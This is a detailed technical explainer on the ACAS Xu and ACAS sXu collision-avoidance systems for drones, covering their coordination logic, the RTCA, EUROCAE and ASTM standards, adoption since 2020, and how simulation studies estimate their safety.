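Well-clear guidance comes from the same tables, although their costs describe collision risk rather than a 4,000 ft boundary. The module projects the encounter forward and uses the costs to estimate when the risk would increase, then adjusts the timing of its alerts to meet DO-365. The remote pilot's display shows the result as bands marking the directions or altitudes to avoid. The pilot can choose any course outside the bands, whereas an advisory specifies the manoeuvre.

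### Coordination between aircraft

Two drones with ACAS Xu have to coordinate their turns as well as their climbs. As with the airliner systems, the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first. Vertical coordination is simple because the aircraft should always go in opposite directions.

No single rule works for coordinating turns. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example each to its own right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. If their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less clear. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu therefore has a separate coordination table. A computer calculates it by solving another Markov decision process, in which the actions are messages instead of manoeuvres. The leading aircraft first looks up its own advisory, then looks up whether to send "do not turn left" or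 "do not turn right".

Advising a drone to turn can interfere with an airliner's vertical advisory. *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories* (Londner, 2015) gives an example. An airliner is descending towards a drone that is climbing slowly near its maximum altitude, and TCAS advises the airliner's crew to keep descending and pass below the drone. At about the same time, the drone receives an advisory to turn. It lacks the power to turn and climb at once, so it starts to descend into the airliner's path.

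Londner simulated several million encounters to measure this danger, using deliberately harsh assumptions. In the main set, the drone ignored its advisory to turn and instead changed its vertical speed towards the airliner's intended path. Londner scored the results by *risk ratio*, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. When the airliner met an ordinary aircraft without collision avoidance, the risk ratio was 0.030 with TCAS on the airliner and 0.014 with ACAS Xa. With TCAS, the drone could change its vertical speed by up to 500 feet a minute without raising the risk ratio above 0.030. Larger changes increased the risk, more steeply for TCAS than for ACAS Xa.

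Londner then made the drone coordinate its vertical movement with the airliner's. If TCAS advised the airliner to climb, the drone behaved as if it had received the message "do not climb", and levelled off if necessary. The risk was then lower than for an ordinary aircraft in every case, with both TCAS and ACAS Xa. Part of the improvement came from limits on the simulated drones' vertical speed, which the ordinary aircraft did not have. But coordination also lowered the risk in nearly every comparison between drones with the same limits, so a drone that avoids traffic by turning still needs vertical coordination.

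RTCA and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, set the rules for this in a separate standard on interoperability, DO-382/ED-264. Riedel describes three protocols, which depend on the equipment of the two aircraft:

| Protocol | When it applies | How the aircraft coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Both have collision avoidance and a transponder | They exchange messages, and the lower address takes priority |
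| Passive | Both have collision avoidance and ADS-B, but neither has a transponder | They follow a similar procedure with broadcast messages |
| Responsive | Only one has a transponder, or an authority has given one aircraft the junior role | The junior aircraft follows the senior one, which ignores the junior's messages |

With several aircraft nearby, each pair coordinates separately.

### How the standard came about

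The FAA's programme office for TCAS and ACAS X sponsored ACAS Xu, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed it. Manufacturers became involved before the design was final. AIN's *ACSS Among Teams Advancing Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) reports that the avionics company ACSS was working with the large-drone makers General Atomics and Northrop Grumman on flight tests of the software.

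RTCA's Special Committee 147, which had also written the TCAS standard, and EUROCAE's Working Group 75 turned the design into *minimum operational performance standards* (MOPS). These are industry documents that specify what equipment must do and how to test that it conforms. Such committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and unions of pilots and controllers. The design team presents its safety and alerting results to them, other organisations often evaluate the design themselves, and the committees publish the standard once they reach a consensus.

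By the joint meeting of 9 September 2020, the final review had produced nearly 900 comments, about 100 of them high priority, but no formal objections. The programme office recorded each change to the algorithms proposed in the comments, the reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and how engineers had checked any change made. The team then repeated its safety simulations, because correcting one part of the logic could have made another worse.

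EUROCAE published its edition of the ACAS Xu standard, ED-275, on 1 December 2020, and RTCA published the American edition, DO-386, on 17 December. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) has 1,935 pages in two volumes.

### What a manufacturer must implement

DO-365 sets requirements for well-clear performance but lets manufacturers choose the algorithm. DO-386 also specifies the algorithms. Volume I contains the performance requirements and test procedures. Volume II contains the algorithms and a commentary on them, with the algorithms written in Julia, a programming language for numerical work.

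Manufacturers can translate the algorithms from Julia into another language and choose their own processor, provided that their equipment produces the outputs specified in the standard's test suite. sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* quotes RTCA as saying that this gives manufacturers "maximum freedom". Even a faithful translation can introduce differences. Reviewers who ran the algorithms in other languages found precision errors in a function that converts angles to a standard range, and the engineers corrected the function before publication.

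Manufacturers must also follow DO-178C, the general guidelines for developing airborne software, and DO-254, the equivalent for electronic hardware. The equipment must continuously monitor its own operation. Manufacturers may build the transponder into the same unit or keep it separate. The display is part of the ground control station, so its requirements are in DO-365.

An appendix to Volume II offers four optional changes:

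- **Altitude limit:** a manufacturer can change the default height of 1,000 ft that the system uses as a cutoff for advisories.
- **Sensitivity:** the software can stretch or shrink the geometry of an encounter before it consults the tables, so that the system alerts more or less readily without new tables.
- **Wind:** the horizontal logic can use airspeed and heading instead of speed and direction over the ground.
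- **Selected traffic:** the crew can designate a particular aircraft for special treatment, as in ACAS Xo.

The committees did not validate these changes, and the test suite does not cover them, so a manufacturer that adopts one has to make its own safety case. The first option matters near airports because the standard system provides guidance only for en-route airspace and does not meet DO-365's additional requirements for flight around terminals.

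### The tables in the standard

The tables for the standardised ACAS Xu total 5 GB, according to Stroeve and Kroon. They have the same form as the score tables described earlier. The well-known neural networks compress a different table, which came from an early prototype and took up just over 2 GB.

Reading the tables takes very little time. In Stroeve and Kroon's simulations on an ordinary PC, a ten-minute encounter required between 600 and 1,200 calls to ACAS Xu, depending on whether one or both aircraft carried it. Each simulation took 0.094 seconds on average, less than 0.2 milliseconds per call.

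### How well it suits European airspace

EUROCAE published the ACAS Xu standard, ED-275, without settling whether the system suits European airspace. The designers had built the system's well-clear function to meet the American standard DO-365, and EUROCAE states in the introduction to ED-275 that ACAS Xu will need further assessment as European concepts mature.

The European standard for detect-and-avoid systems, ED-271, defines "well clear" differently from the American standard. Riedel describes the European boundary for an intruder that does not report having collision avoidance as a flattened sphere that extends about 3,040 ft horizontally and 500 ft vertically. The American boundary is wider but slightly shallower, and adds a 35-second time limit. It also depends on how the drone detects the intruder, whereas the European one depends on the intruder's collision avoidance equipment.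 ACAS Xu could therefore alert too early or too late for European rules even if it worked as specified. ED-271 does not yet give alerting thresholds, so a direct comparison is not possible.

Stroeve and Kroon, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, found a more practical problem called *livelock*, in which two aircraft keep avoiding each other but never manage to pass. In one simulation, two aircraft flew at equal speed on paths converging at 45 degrees, and only one followed ACAS Xu's well-clear guidance. Its pilot turned away in response to the guidance bands. Once the bands cleared, the pilot turned back towards the original course, and the conflict returned. After ten minutes of this, the diversion had added 15.5 km to the flight.

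This happens because ACAS Xu has no information about where the drone is going. It indicates which directions to avoid now, but not which route back would avoid a new conflict. Stroeve and Kroon compared it with their own route planner, which typically sent one aircraft behind the other. Over eight encounters without sensor errors, tested with several pilot delays and equipment combinations, ACAS Xu added an average of 8.0 km per encounter, compared with 0.9 km for the planner.

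These figures do not measure how often livelock would occur in service. All eight encounters put the aircraft on an exact collision course at the same altitude, and the simulated pilots followed the bands strictly and turned back as soon as they could. Earlier simulations with human pilots did not produce livelock, although some pilots returned to their route too soon. The planner also had an advantage because it assumed that all the aircraft would share their planned routes and accept a common solution. Even so, the result reveals a weakness in the well-clear guidance, especially for a drone that follows it automatically.

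### Adoption since 2020

Equipment built to a published standard still needs regulatory approval before it can be installed. In the United States, the FAA turns a MOPS into a *technical standard order*, or TSO, under which manufacturers can apply for approval of their units. Installing a unit on each type of aircraft then requires a separate approval.

The TSO for ACAS X on airliners, TSO-C219, took effect in February 2020 and covers only ACAS Xa and Xo. According to slides on the FAA website in May 2025, no manufacturer had applied for or received certification under it. The FAA was then reviewing a revised version to match its European equivalent.

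ACAS Xu appears to have a different route to approval. DO-386 treats it as a Class 3 system under DO-365, and the FAA bases TSO-C211a, its order for detect-and-avoid equipment, on DO-365C. That order and TSO-C212a, which covers air-to-air radar, took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. The radar order includes the two classes that support ACAS Xu, so a manufacturer can now seek approval for a radar designed to work with it. The ACAS Xu standard itself had changed little by then, and a standards catalogue still listed the December 2020 edition of DO-386 as the latest in June 2026.

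The airliner version, ACAS Xa, is further ahead internationally. ICAO has adopted it as a standard, according to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, which proposed rule changes to allow its use in European airspace. The rules that require airliners to carry collision avoidance do not apply to most drones, so the main incentive to install ACAS Xu is access to shared airspace.

Some groundwork for products is in place. SAE's *735C Traffic Computer, ACAS-X, and ADS-B Functionality* (2022) defines how ACAS X equipment, including ACAS Xu, connects to other avionics. Sagetech, an avionics company that sat on the RTCA committees, markets a line of ACAS X products. Unmanned Systems Technology's promotional article *Ensuring UAV Safety with ACAS X Collision Avoidance Technology* describes them as combining transponder-based surveillance with detection of aircraft that do not transmit.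 In 2024, Merlin Labs, which develops automated flight systems, was planning with MIT Lincoln Laboratory to integrate ACAS Xu into a commercial system, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous*.

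## What did ACAS sXu change for small drones?

ACAS sXu is the ACAS X system for small drones. ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, serves aircraft that have a transponder, broadcast their position by ADS-B and fly under air traffic control, according to RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) for the committee that writes the standards. The drones that need sXu are "less equipped to surveil and coordinate with other aircraft", according to the 2022 *Terms of Reference*. As with ACAS Xu, a computer works out the scores in advance. The main changes are in where a drone gets its information about traffic and how close it may come to different kinds of intruder.

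According to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed sXu with the FAA, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Alvarez, Jessen and colleagues presented the design in *ACAS sXu: Robust Decentralized Detect and Avoid for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). The design is decentralised, so no central controller assigns manoeuvres to the drones.

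### Why the larger system does not fit

Definitions of a small drone vary. *Low-SWAP Detect and Avoid* (2019), a presentation at a Lincoln Laboratory workshop, sets the limit at 55 lb and adds that such drones then flew below 400 ft. The *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442, 2023), from the standards body ASTM International, applies to drones up to 25 ft across that fly slower than 100 knots. DO-365, the standard that ACAS Xu's well-clear alerts have to meet, excludes small drones below 400 ft, according to RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022).

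These drones can carry very little. *Small UAS Rapid Prototyping and Evaluation Testbed* (Owen, Klaus and colleagues, 2018) describes a quadrotor that weighed 3.3 lb, could lift another 0.9 lb and flew for 25 minutes. Even some drones heavier than 55 lb cannot carry the radar in the first version of DO-365. An ADS-B receiver is far lighter. The one Owen and colleagues flew weighed 5 grams and detected aircraft up to 200 miles away, but it can detect only aircraft that broadcast. Under F3442, small drones are expected to encounter helicopters, crop dusters and ultralights, some of which do not broadcast. To detect those, MIT Lincoln Laboratory applied to test a small radar from Fortem Technologies in FAA-funded work.

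Small drones are also hard for others to detect. F3442 assumes that they have neither a transponder nor an ADS-B transmitter, and that no controller is separating them from other traffic. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, so pilots of crewed aircraft get no advisory about the drone, and the drone has to do nearly all the work of avoiding a collision.

Speed is another mismatch. Irfan, Julian and colleagues describe an early sXu prototype table in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. It covers ownship speeds from 100 to 472 ft per second, or about 59 to 280 knots. The quadrotor in Owen's tests could hover and had a top speed of 55 mph, about 81 ft per second, so even its top speed was below the table's minimum. A turn advisory is also of little use to a hovering drone, because turning on the spot does not move it out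 of the way. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) discusses speed changes as an alternative for air taxis, which can also hover.

*Learning-to-Fly* (2020) points out that, near the ground, ACAS Xu could steer a drone away from another drone and close to a fixed obstacle. Two small drones can also safely pass much closer to each other than either could to a helicopter, so the 500 ft in the definition of an NMAC is a large separation for a pair of three-pound aircraft.

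### Adapting the ACAS Xu logic

In 2017, Owen, who later co-wrote the 2019 paper on sXu, tested a forerunner of it with colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory. They ran the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, aboard each drone. The tables were too large for its memory, so the team removed some of the vertical samples. With the reduced tables, the system was worse at detecting when an intruder was safely above or below, which made unnecessary turns more likely.

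The ACAS Xu logic of the time kept aircraft at least 1,500 ft apart horizontally. Owen and colleagues then scaled this distance to one half (750 ft) for encounters with crewed aircraft and one tenth (150 ft) for encounters with other small drones. At the one-tenth setting, a drone 500 ft away in effect gets the scores that the original logic would give an aircraft 5,000 ft away. The ACAS Xu standard later offered manufacturers the option of a similar adjustment.

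Reducing the distances alone left the logic too sensitive, because small drones can manoeuvre more sharply than the aircraft the logic was designed for. The team therefore also scaled time by a factor of three, so the logic treated the aircraft as moving more slowly.

Scaling let the team reuse existing tables, but the onboard software could not choose between the two settings, so the team selected one by hand for each part of the tests. A drone that met a helicopter and another drone at the same time would need both settings. The distances were also settings for an experiment that the team published almost five years before RTCA approved the sXu standard.

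### Traffic information from outside the drone

An sXu drone can detect other aircraft with its own sensors, usually radar, or receive their positions over a shared data link, according to *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022). Tracking software then estimates each intruder's position and speed, and the logic decides whether to issue an advisory. The 2017 prototype could take tracks from four sources:

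| Source | How the information reaches the drone | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared telemetry | Each drone sends its position to a ground station, which relays it to the others | All the drones must use the same ground network |
| Phone on the intruder | The phone sends its GPS position over 4G to remote servers, which forward a track | The intruder has to carry the phone and have cellular coverage |
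| FAA ground radars | A server combines the signals of three radars and forwards a track over a cellular link | The radars could not track the small drones |
| Onboard ADS-B receiver | The drone receives broadcasts directly | It detects only aircraft that broadcast |

Shared telemetry can also spread the cost of equipment across a group of drones. If one drone has an ADS-B receiver, the ground station can pass that drone's traffic information to the others.

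Outside sources save weight but make the drone depend on someone else's sensors and on the link. In Owen's tests, the radar feed for a crewed aircraft updated only every three seconds on average, and the reported position sometimes jumped. One jump delayed an alert, and the aircraft passed 379 ft apart horizontally, about half the intended 750 ft. They were kept 700 ft apart in altitude for safety, but the same error at a shared altitude would have produced a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

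#### Where the logic runs

The computer that selects the advisory can be on the drone or on the ground. A ground computer can be much more powerful, but its commands travel over a radio link that adds delay and sometimes loses messages. For this reason, the Lincoln Laboratory team put the avoidance logic on board, even when remote servers did the tracking. A drone with its own sensors could then still avoid traffic if a central traffic management service failed. F3442 allows any combination of airborne and ground equipment.

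The prototype also responded to advisories without waiting for a pilot. When the logic issued an advisory, the software replaced the drone's flight plan with two new waypoints along the recommended direction. If the advisory reversed, the software immediately replaced the plan again. If the advisory only called for a sharper turn in the same direction, the software replaced the plan only when the change was large enough. Once the logic had returned "clear of conflict" for a set time, the software restored the original plan at the point where the drone had left it. This wait made the drone less likely to turn straight back into the conflict.

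Writing waypoints was slow when the original plan was long or the link was poor. A faster method sent the equivalent of joystick commands directly to the autopilot, but it did not yet correct for wind and took control away from the safety pilot, so the team mostly used waypoints.

### Other drones, terrain and right of way

Irfan and colleagues describe sXu as a way to avoid crewed aircraft and large drones. R&D World later described it as also avoiding other small drones, and as working "in the presence of obstacles and terrain". The sXu tables cannot by themselves account for obstacles and terrain, because the seven variables in the prototype's horizontal table describe only the two aircraft and the previous advisory. Information about a hill or a mast has to enter at another stage. Other ACAS X systems handle the ground with online costs, which can rule out a descent at low altitude.

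Two drones that avoid each other also need compatible manoeuvres. Large drones with ACAS Xu coordinate through transponder or ADS-B signals, but F3442 assumes that small drones transmit neither, so they need another link, such as the shared telemetry in the 2017 tests. RTCA's programme management committee approved the sXu standard and accepted a white paper on communication between vehicles at the same meeting.

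Under DO-382, the drone takes the junior role against an aircraft with a transponder. ASTM's specification for small drones sets the well-clear boundary for crewed aircraft at 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft above or below. Under the specification, staying outside this boundary supports compliance with right-of-way rules. The DO-365 boundary for large drones en route is twice as wide and includes a time limit.

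### How sXu stores its logic

The sXu logic is a set of lookup tables, and the evidence does not show a neural network in any part of it. Irfan and colleagues report that sXu has separate tables for vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, which a computer fills by dynamic programming. They also describe further logic that decides which kind of manoeuvre to issue. The prototype reads its tables by nearest-neighbour lookup. When Irfan and colleagues wrote, engineers had integrated and flown this tabular version but were still planning a neural-network version.

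The horizontal table of the early prototype has these dimensions:

| Variable | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 20 |
| Bearing of the intruder | 41 |
| Angle between the headings | 41 |
| Ownship speed | 6 |
| Intruder speed | 12 |
| Time to loss of vertical separation | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

Multiplying these gives about 121 million states. Each state needs a score for five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second. At four bytes per score, the table takes up a little over 2 GB, which is a serious burden for a small drone, as the Raspberry Pi example showed.

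Irfan and colleagues trained 50 small neural networks on this table, one for each pair of previous advisory and time value, and reduced the storage to 792 kilobytes. These networks are separate from the better-known 45-network array, which approximates an early ACAS Xu table. Neither set is the standardised system. Irfan and colleagues refer readers to ASTM or RTCA for the official sXu table.

### DO-396 and the ASTM specification

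Two standards bodies, ASTM and RTCA, worked on sXu in parallel. In the first edition of F3442, approved in May 2020, ASTM (2020) named sXu as the intended reference architecture. By then sXu had flown at Griffiss Airport in New York State, as Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) reported, but it had no published standard. In December, RTCA (2020) announced that the two organisations would develop the requirements and test procedures together.

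RTCA's standard for sXu is DO-396. Its second volume contains the algorithms, as in the ACAS Xu standard. RTCA's programme management committee approved both volumes for publication in December 2022, according to its *Standards Oversight Committee Acts on Emerging Technologies and Safety Oversight* (2022). Less than two months later, ASTM approved the new edition of F3442, which kept the reference to sXu.

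DO-396 specifies a particular system, while F3442 sets safety thresholds for any detect-and-avoid system, whether it uses radar, cameras, microphones or a combination. A reference architecture is an example of a suitable design that manufacturers do not have to use.

F3442 scores a system by two ratios, the risk ratio for NMACs and a similar ratio for loss of well clear. Each divides the probability of the event with the system by its probability without it. Suppose that 1,000 encounters without a system lead to 200 losses of well clear and 20 NMACs. A system that reduces these to 80 and 4 has a loss-of-well-clear ratio of 0.4 and a risk ratio of 0.2. A system that always waits until the last moment might also cut the NMACs to 4 but leave all 200 losses of well clear, so its risk ratio would still be 0.2 but its loss-of-well-clear ratio would be 1. ASTM includes the loss-of-well-clear ratio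 to ensure that some of the avoidance happens early.

Both ratios cover the complete system, including the sensors, so a manufacturer cannot meet F3442 by installing the sXu tables alone. The same tables could pass with a good radar and fail with a poor one. The 2023 edition covers only crewed intruders. It does not test whether drones avoid each other or avoid terrain and obstacles, two of the features that distinguish sXu from ACAS Xu.

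### Assessment in Europe

EUROCAE published its own edition of the ACAS Xu standard, but for sXu it first examined whether the American system could be used in Europe. Its working group on uncrewed aircraft did this as part of its work on a standard for detect-and-avoid at very low level. In the draft opened for consultation, EUROCAE asked whether sXu "would be implementable in certain airspace", given European constraints.

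The result was ER-032, EUROCAE's *European Industry Position Report on RTCA SC-147 ACAS sXu* (2024), which EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) announced on 28 November. It analyses DO-396 and assesses whether sXu could feasibly be used in the European Union, including whether it is compatible with U-space, the EU's framework of digital traffic services for drones. U-space is relevant to the design because services that share drones' positions over a network are similar to one of the sources sXu can use. The report does not itself set requirements for equipment.

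European standards for detect-and-avoid are also moving away from a prescribed algorithm. EUROCAE's draft standard for drones will judge equipment by its performance, according to RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025). Under such a standard, an sXu manufacturer would have to show that the system performs well enough in European traffic, not just that it faithfully copies the American algorithm.

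### Developments since publication

By October 2024 the RTCA committee regarded sXu as finished and had removed it from its list of work, according to RTCA's *SC-147/WG-75 October 3, 2024 Plenary* (2024). That December, RTCA's programme management committee approved a new work programme for the committee that included a revision of the ACAS Xu standard but not of DO-396. At the October meeting, the FAA's co-chair said that buyers of an ACAS X standard would soon be able to get its algorithms as Julia source code, so a small manufacturer would not have to retype them from a printed document.

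The ACAS X committee turned to ACAS Xr and to a standard for the equipment that interrogates transponders and receives ADS-B. The standard includes an antenna suitable for smaller drones, but the antenna is for drones that fly in the same kinds of operation as ACAS Xu and Xr. In June 2025 the committee planned to finish the standard in August 2026. EUROCAE's part in this work may be ending, as RTCA (2025) understood in December 2025 that EUROCAE intended to close Working Group 75, RTCA's partner on ACAS X.

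ASTM's specification is changing faster than DO-396. ASTM published a new edition of F3442 in 2025, and the committee began revising it again that July, according to ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). The revision plan refers to new probability-based definitions of loss of well clear and near collision, so the fixed distances in the 2023 edition may no longer apply. It also covers ground obstacles, pilots who supervise several drones at once, and the size of "shielded" airspace. Shielded airspace is the space close to structures such as power lines, where crewed aircraft rarely fly and a drone may need less protection from them.

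## How is the logic tested in simulation, and how safe does it prove?

ASTM and RTCA judge collision avoidance by probabilities that no trial in real traffic could measure. Katz and colleagues put the collision rate for jet transports at about one per 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly a little more than 75 million hours a year. That is one collision every eight or nine years, so a trial on a few airliners would almost certainly include no collisions, even if the system were bad. Engineers instead simulate millions of encounters with and without the system and count the near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

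### Where the simulated encounters come from

The encounters come from an encounter model. To build it, engineers search radar records for pairs of aircraft that passed close to each other, extract variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate, and fit a probability distribution to these variables.

The variables depend on one another. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, and a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce many fast aircraft near the ground. Engineers therefore use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it.

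Suppose that 60% of aircraft fly low and 40% fly high, and that 10% of the low ones and 80% of the high ones are fast. The network first draws the altitude and then draws the speed from the row for that altitude, so 6% of its aircraft are both low and fast. If it instead drew speed from the overall share of fast aircraft, 38%, regardless of altitude, 23% of its aircraft would be low and fast, nearly four times the correct share. In a real model, an algorithm finds the arrows from dependencies in the data.

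An encounter model usually has two such networks. The simulator draws the aircraft's starting positions and speeds from the first. It then steps forward one second at a time using the second, a *dynamic* Bayesian network, which gives the probabilities of the next second's values based on the current ones, so an aircraft in a turn will probably still be turning a second later. When the collision avoidance system issues an advisory, the simulated pilot leaves this random path to follow it.

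Aircraft under air traffic control need a different model from aircraft outside it. A controller who sees two aircraft converging will instruct one to turn or level off, which makes their paths related, so a *correlated* model samples the two paths jointly. The standard U.S. model of this kind is the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Encounter Model (LLCEM), which is based on nine months of radar data from 2007 and 2008. Pilots who fly by sight without a controller usually do not know each other's plans, so an *uncorrelated* model samples their paths independently and then places the two aircraft near each other.

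Engineers have built uncorrelated models for many kinds of aircraft, including gliders, balloons, helicopter air ambulances and hobby drones. The model for small uncrewed aircraft uses maps of infrastructure, and modellers rely on expert judgement for aircraft types too new to have any records. Designers also add sets of encounters for particular hazards. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* includes a set in which the ownship hovers while the intruder loiters, passes through, lands or takes off.

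#### Weights for rare encounters

Most encounters in a realistic model are harmless because the aircraft miss each other by a wide margin, so sampling encounters at their real frequencies would use most of the simulation time on these. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then gives each a smaller weight in the result to compensate.

For example, suppose that 1% of real encounters are on course to pass very close. An engineer simulates 100,000 encounters and makes half of them close. Each close encounter has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If the close half produces 500 NMACs and the other half none, the estimated probability is 500 × 0.02 ÷ 100,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling at the real frequencies would have produced only about ten NMACs, and chance alone moves a count of ten by about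 30% either way, compared with less than 5% for a count of 500.

The method can go wrong if the engineer misjudges which encounters are dangerous. In this example, one NMAC in the half assumed to be harmless would count as much as 99 in the close half. The cross-entropy method, which Katz and colleagues describe, reduces this problem by shifting the sampling over several rounds towards the encounters that produced failures.

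### Risk ratio, induced NMACs and alerts

The main safety score is the risk ratio. To calculate it, the simulator runs every encounter with and without the system, which also reveals where the remaining NMACs come from. Suppose that 100,000 equally weighted encounters give these counts:

| | NMAC without the system | No NMAC without the system |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC with the system | 40 | 20 |
| No NMAC with the system | 1,960 | 97,980 |

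There are 2,000 NMACs without the system and 60 with it, so the risk ratio is 0.03. The system failed to resolve 40 of the original NMACs. The other 20 are *induced*, meaning they happened only because of the system's advisories. Two systems can therefore have the same risk ratio even if one induces far more NMACs than the other.

A system that alerted in every encounter might achieve a very low risk ratio, so engineers also count how often it alerts in encounters that were safe anyway. They count reversals, and advisories that send an aircraft through the intruder's altitude. *Split* advisories, in which the system announces clear of conflict and then alerts again, are also undesirable because they make pilots doubt the system.

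### How many encounters a comparison needs

The number of simulated encounters matters most when comparing two good systems. Suppose system A has an NMAC once in 10,000 encounters and system B has 20% fewer. The standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, and the standard deviation of the difference between two independent counts is roughly the square root of their sum.

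| Encounters per system | Expected NMACs, A | Expected NMACs, B | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 100 | 80 | 1.5 |
| 4 million | 400 | 320 | 3.0 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 800 | 4.7 |

Chance alone produces a difference of two standard deviations or more about one time in twenty, so a million encounters are not enough to tell whether the two systems differ in risk. An engineer needs about 3.5 million encounters for each system to have an 80% chance of seeing a difference that large. If B halved the risk instead, about 470,000 would be enough.

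Running both systems on the same encounters makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, among a million encounters, both systems fail in 70, only A fails in another 30, and only B fails in another 10. The 70 shared failures do not affect the difference, which is still 20 but now has a standard deviation of only √40, or about 6.3, so it is more than three standard deviations from zero. The same method also works for comparing a table with a neural network that approximates it.

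Lincoln Laboratory's tests of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, show that testing the logic takes millions of simulated encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces figures that the FAA presented to RTCA. On nearly 6 million encounters from LLCEM, the probability of an NMAC was 0.000218 with TCAS and 0.000174 with ACAS Xa, a reduction of about 20%. On another set of 75 million encounters, the reduction was 17%. On a set of 100,000 much harder encounters, TCAS failed 4.1% of the time and ACAS Xa 1.9%, a reduction of 54%. Because the reduction varies so much between encounter sets, a percentage means little unless the set is named.

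ACAS Xa also issued fewer alerts than TCAS. In 293,101 encounters, TCAS issued 252,656 alerts and ACAS Xa 121,267, counting each aircraft separately. Reversals fell from 1,029 to 556.

### Results for ACAS Xu and sXu

The studies of ACAS Xu are narrower in scope. In the harshest runs of the 2015 study by Londner, the drone ignored its advisory to turn and moved vertically towards the crewed aircraft. In another set of runs, the drone turned as advised but still made the dangerous vertical move and did not coordinate with the crewed aircraft.

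Londner drew the encounters from LLCEM. The crewed aircraft's sensors had the errors that the TCAS standard allows, while the drone's sensors were perfect. Both aircraft responded to a first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three. When the drone turned, the risk ratio was lower than for an ordinary intruder (0.030 with TCAS, 0.014 with ACAS Xa) in every case except one, in which the most agile drone changed its vertical speed by 1,500 ft a minute against TCAS.

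The risk of an NMAC depended on how far apart the two systems alerted. In the harshest runs with the most agile drone, TCAS alerted 7.0 seconds after ACAS Xu on average, but only 2.7 seconds after it in the encounters that ended in an NMAC. If the drone moves well before TCAS chooses a direction, TCAS can take the move into account, and if the drone moves much later, the aircraft have usually resolved the conflict. The risk is highest between these two cases. With ACAS Xa on the crewed aircraft, many of the NMACs occurred when ACAS Xu alerted six seconds after ACAS Xa, just as the crewed aircraft was starting to respond. Londner traced this to an unwanted reversal in the version of ACAS Xa under test and did not expect later versions to have it.

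These ratios measure how the two systems perform together in a deliberately bad situation, not how safe ACAS Xu is in normal use. The study also left out ACAS Xu's vertical advisories, and the drone's perfect sensors made its turns better than they would be in service.

Stroeve and Kroon did include sensor errors, and ran the Julia code from the published standard instead of a prototype. They assumed random errors with a standard deviation of 37.8 metres (124 ft) in the drone's own position and 12 degrees in bearings from transponder replies. They ran each of their eight encounters 100 times for every combination of errors, delays and equipment. The drones often lost well clear, and the outcome changed noticeably with the sensor errors and the pilot's delay. But the simulated pilots followed only the well-clear guidance, not the advisories, and eight hand-picked encounters cannot give a risk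 ratio for an airspace.

| Study | Encounters | Sensors | Delay before responding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Londner | Several million from LLCEM, drone against crewed aircraft | Errors on the crewed aircraft only | 5 s, then 3 s | When the drone turned, risk ratios below the ordinary-intruder figures with one exception |
| Stroeve and Kroon | Eight scripted, drone against drone | Errors in position, range and bearing | 1, 4 or 12 s, or random with a mean of 4 s | Frequent loss of well clear, no risk ratio |

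A larger Lincoln Laboratory study for NASA, *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022), covers the same kind of drone but tests DAIDALUS, NASA's rule-based reference algorithm for the DO-365 standard. Some runs combined DAIDALUS with TCAS II. The study leaves ACAS Xu to future work, so its risk ratios are not results for that system, but its method shows what a safety case for a regulator involves.

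Serres and colleagues simulated at least a million encounters for each scenario, with separate sets for aircraft under air traffic control, aircraft outside it and flight near airports. The simulated radar had a random angular error of one degree, which displaces an intruder four nautical miles away by about 420 ft, plus a constant error of up to half a degree. The intruders had no collision avoidance. The team also cut the drone's control link for short periods and found that the three-second interruption allowed by the standard was acceptable. They modelled equipment that was working normally and left failures to a separate analysis by MITRE.

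The encounter models were a weak point in testing ACAS sXu. Underhill and Weinert (2021), in *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, report that Lincoln Laboratory's existing models were not sufficient for small drones below 500 ft. They identified which uncorrelated models could be used instead to test a system against ASTM's F3442, so a risk ratio under that specification depends partly on the choice of model.

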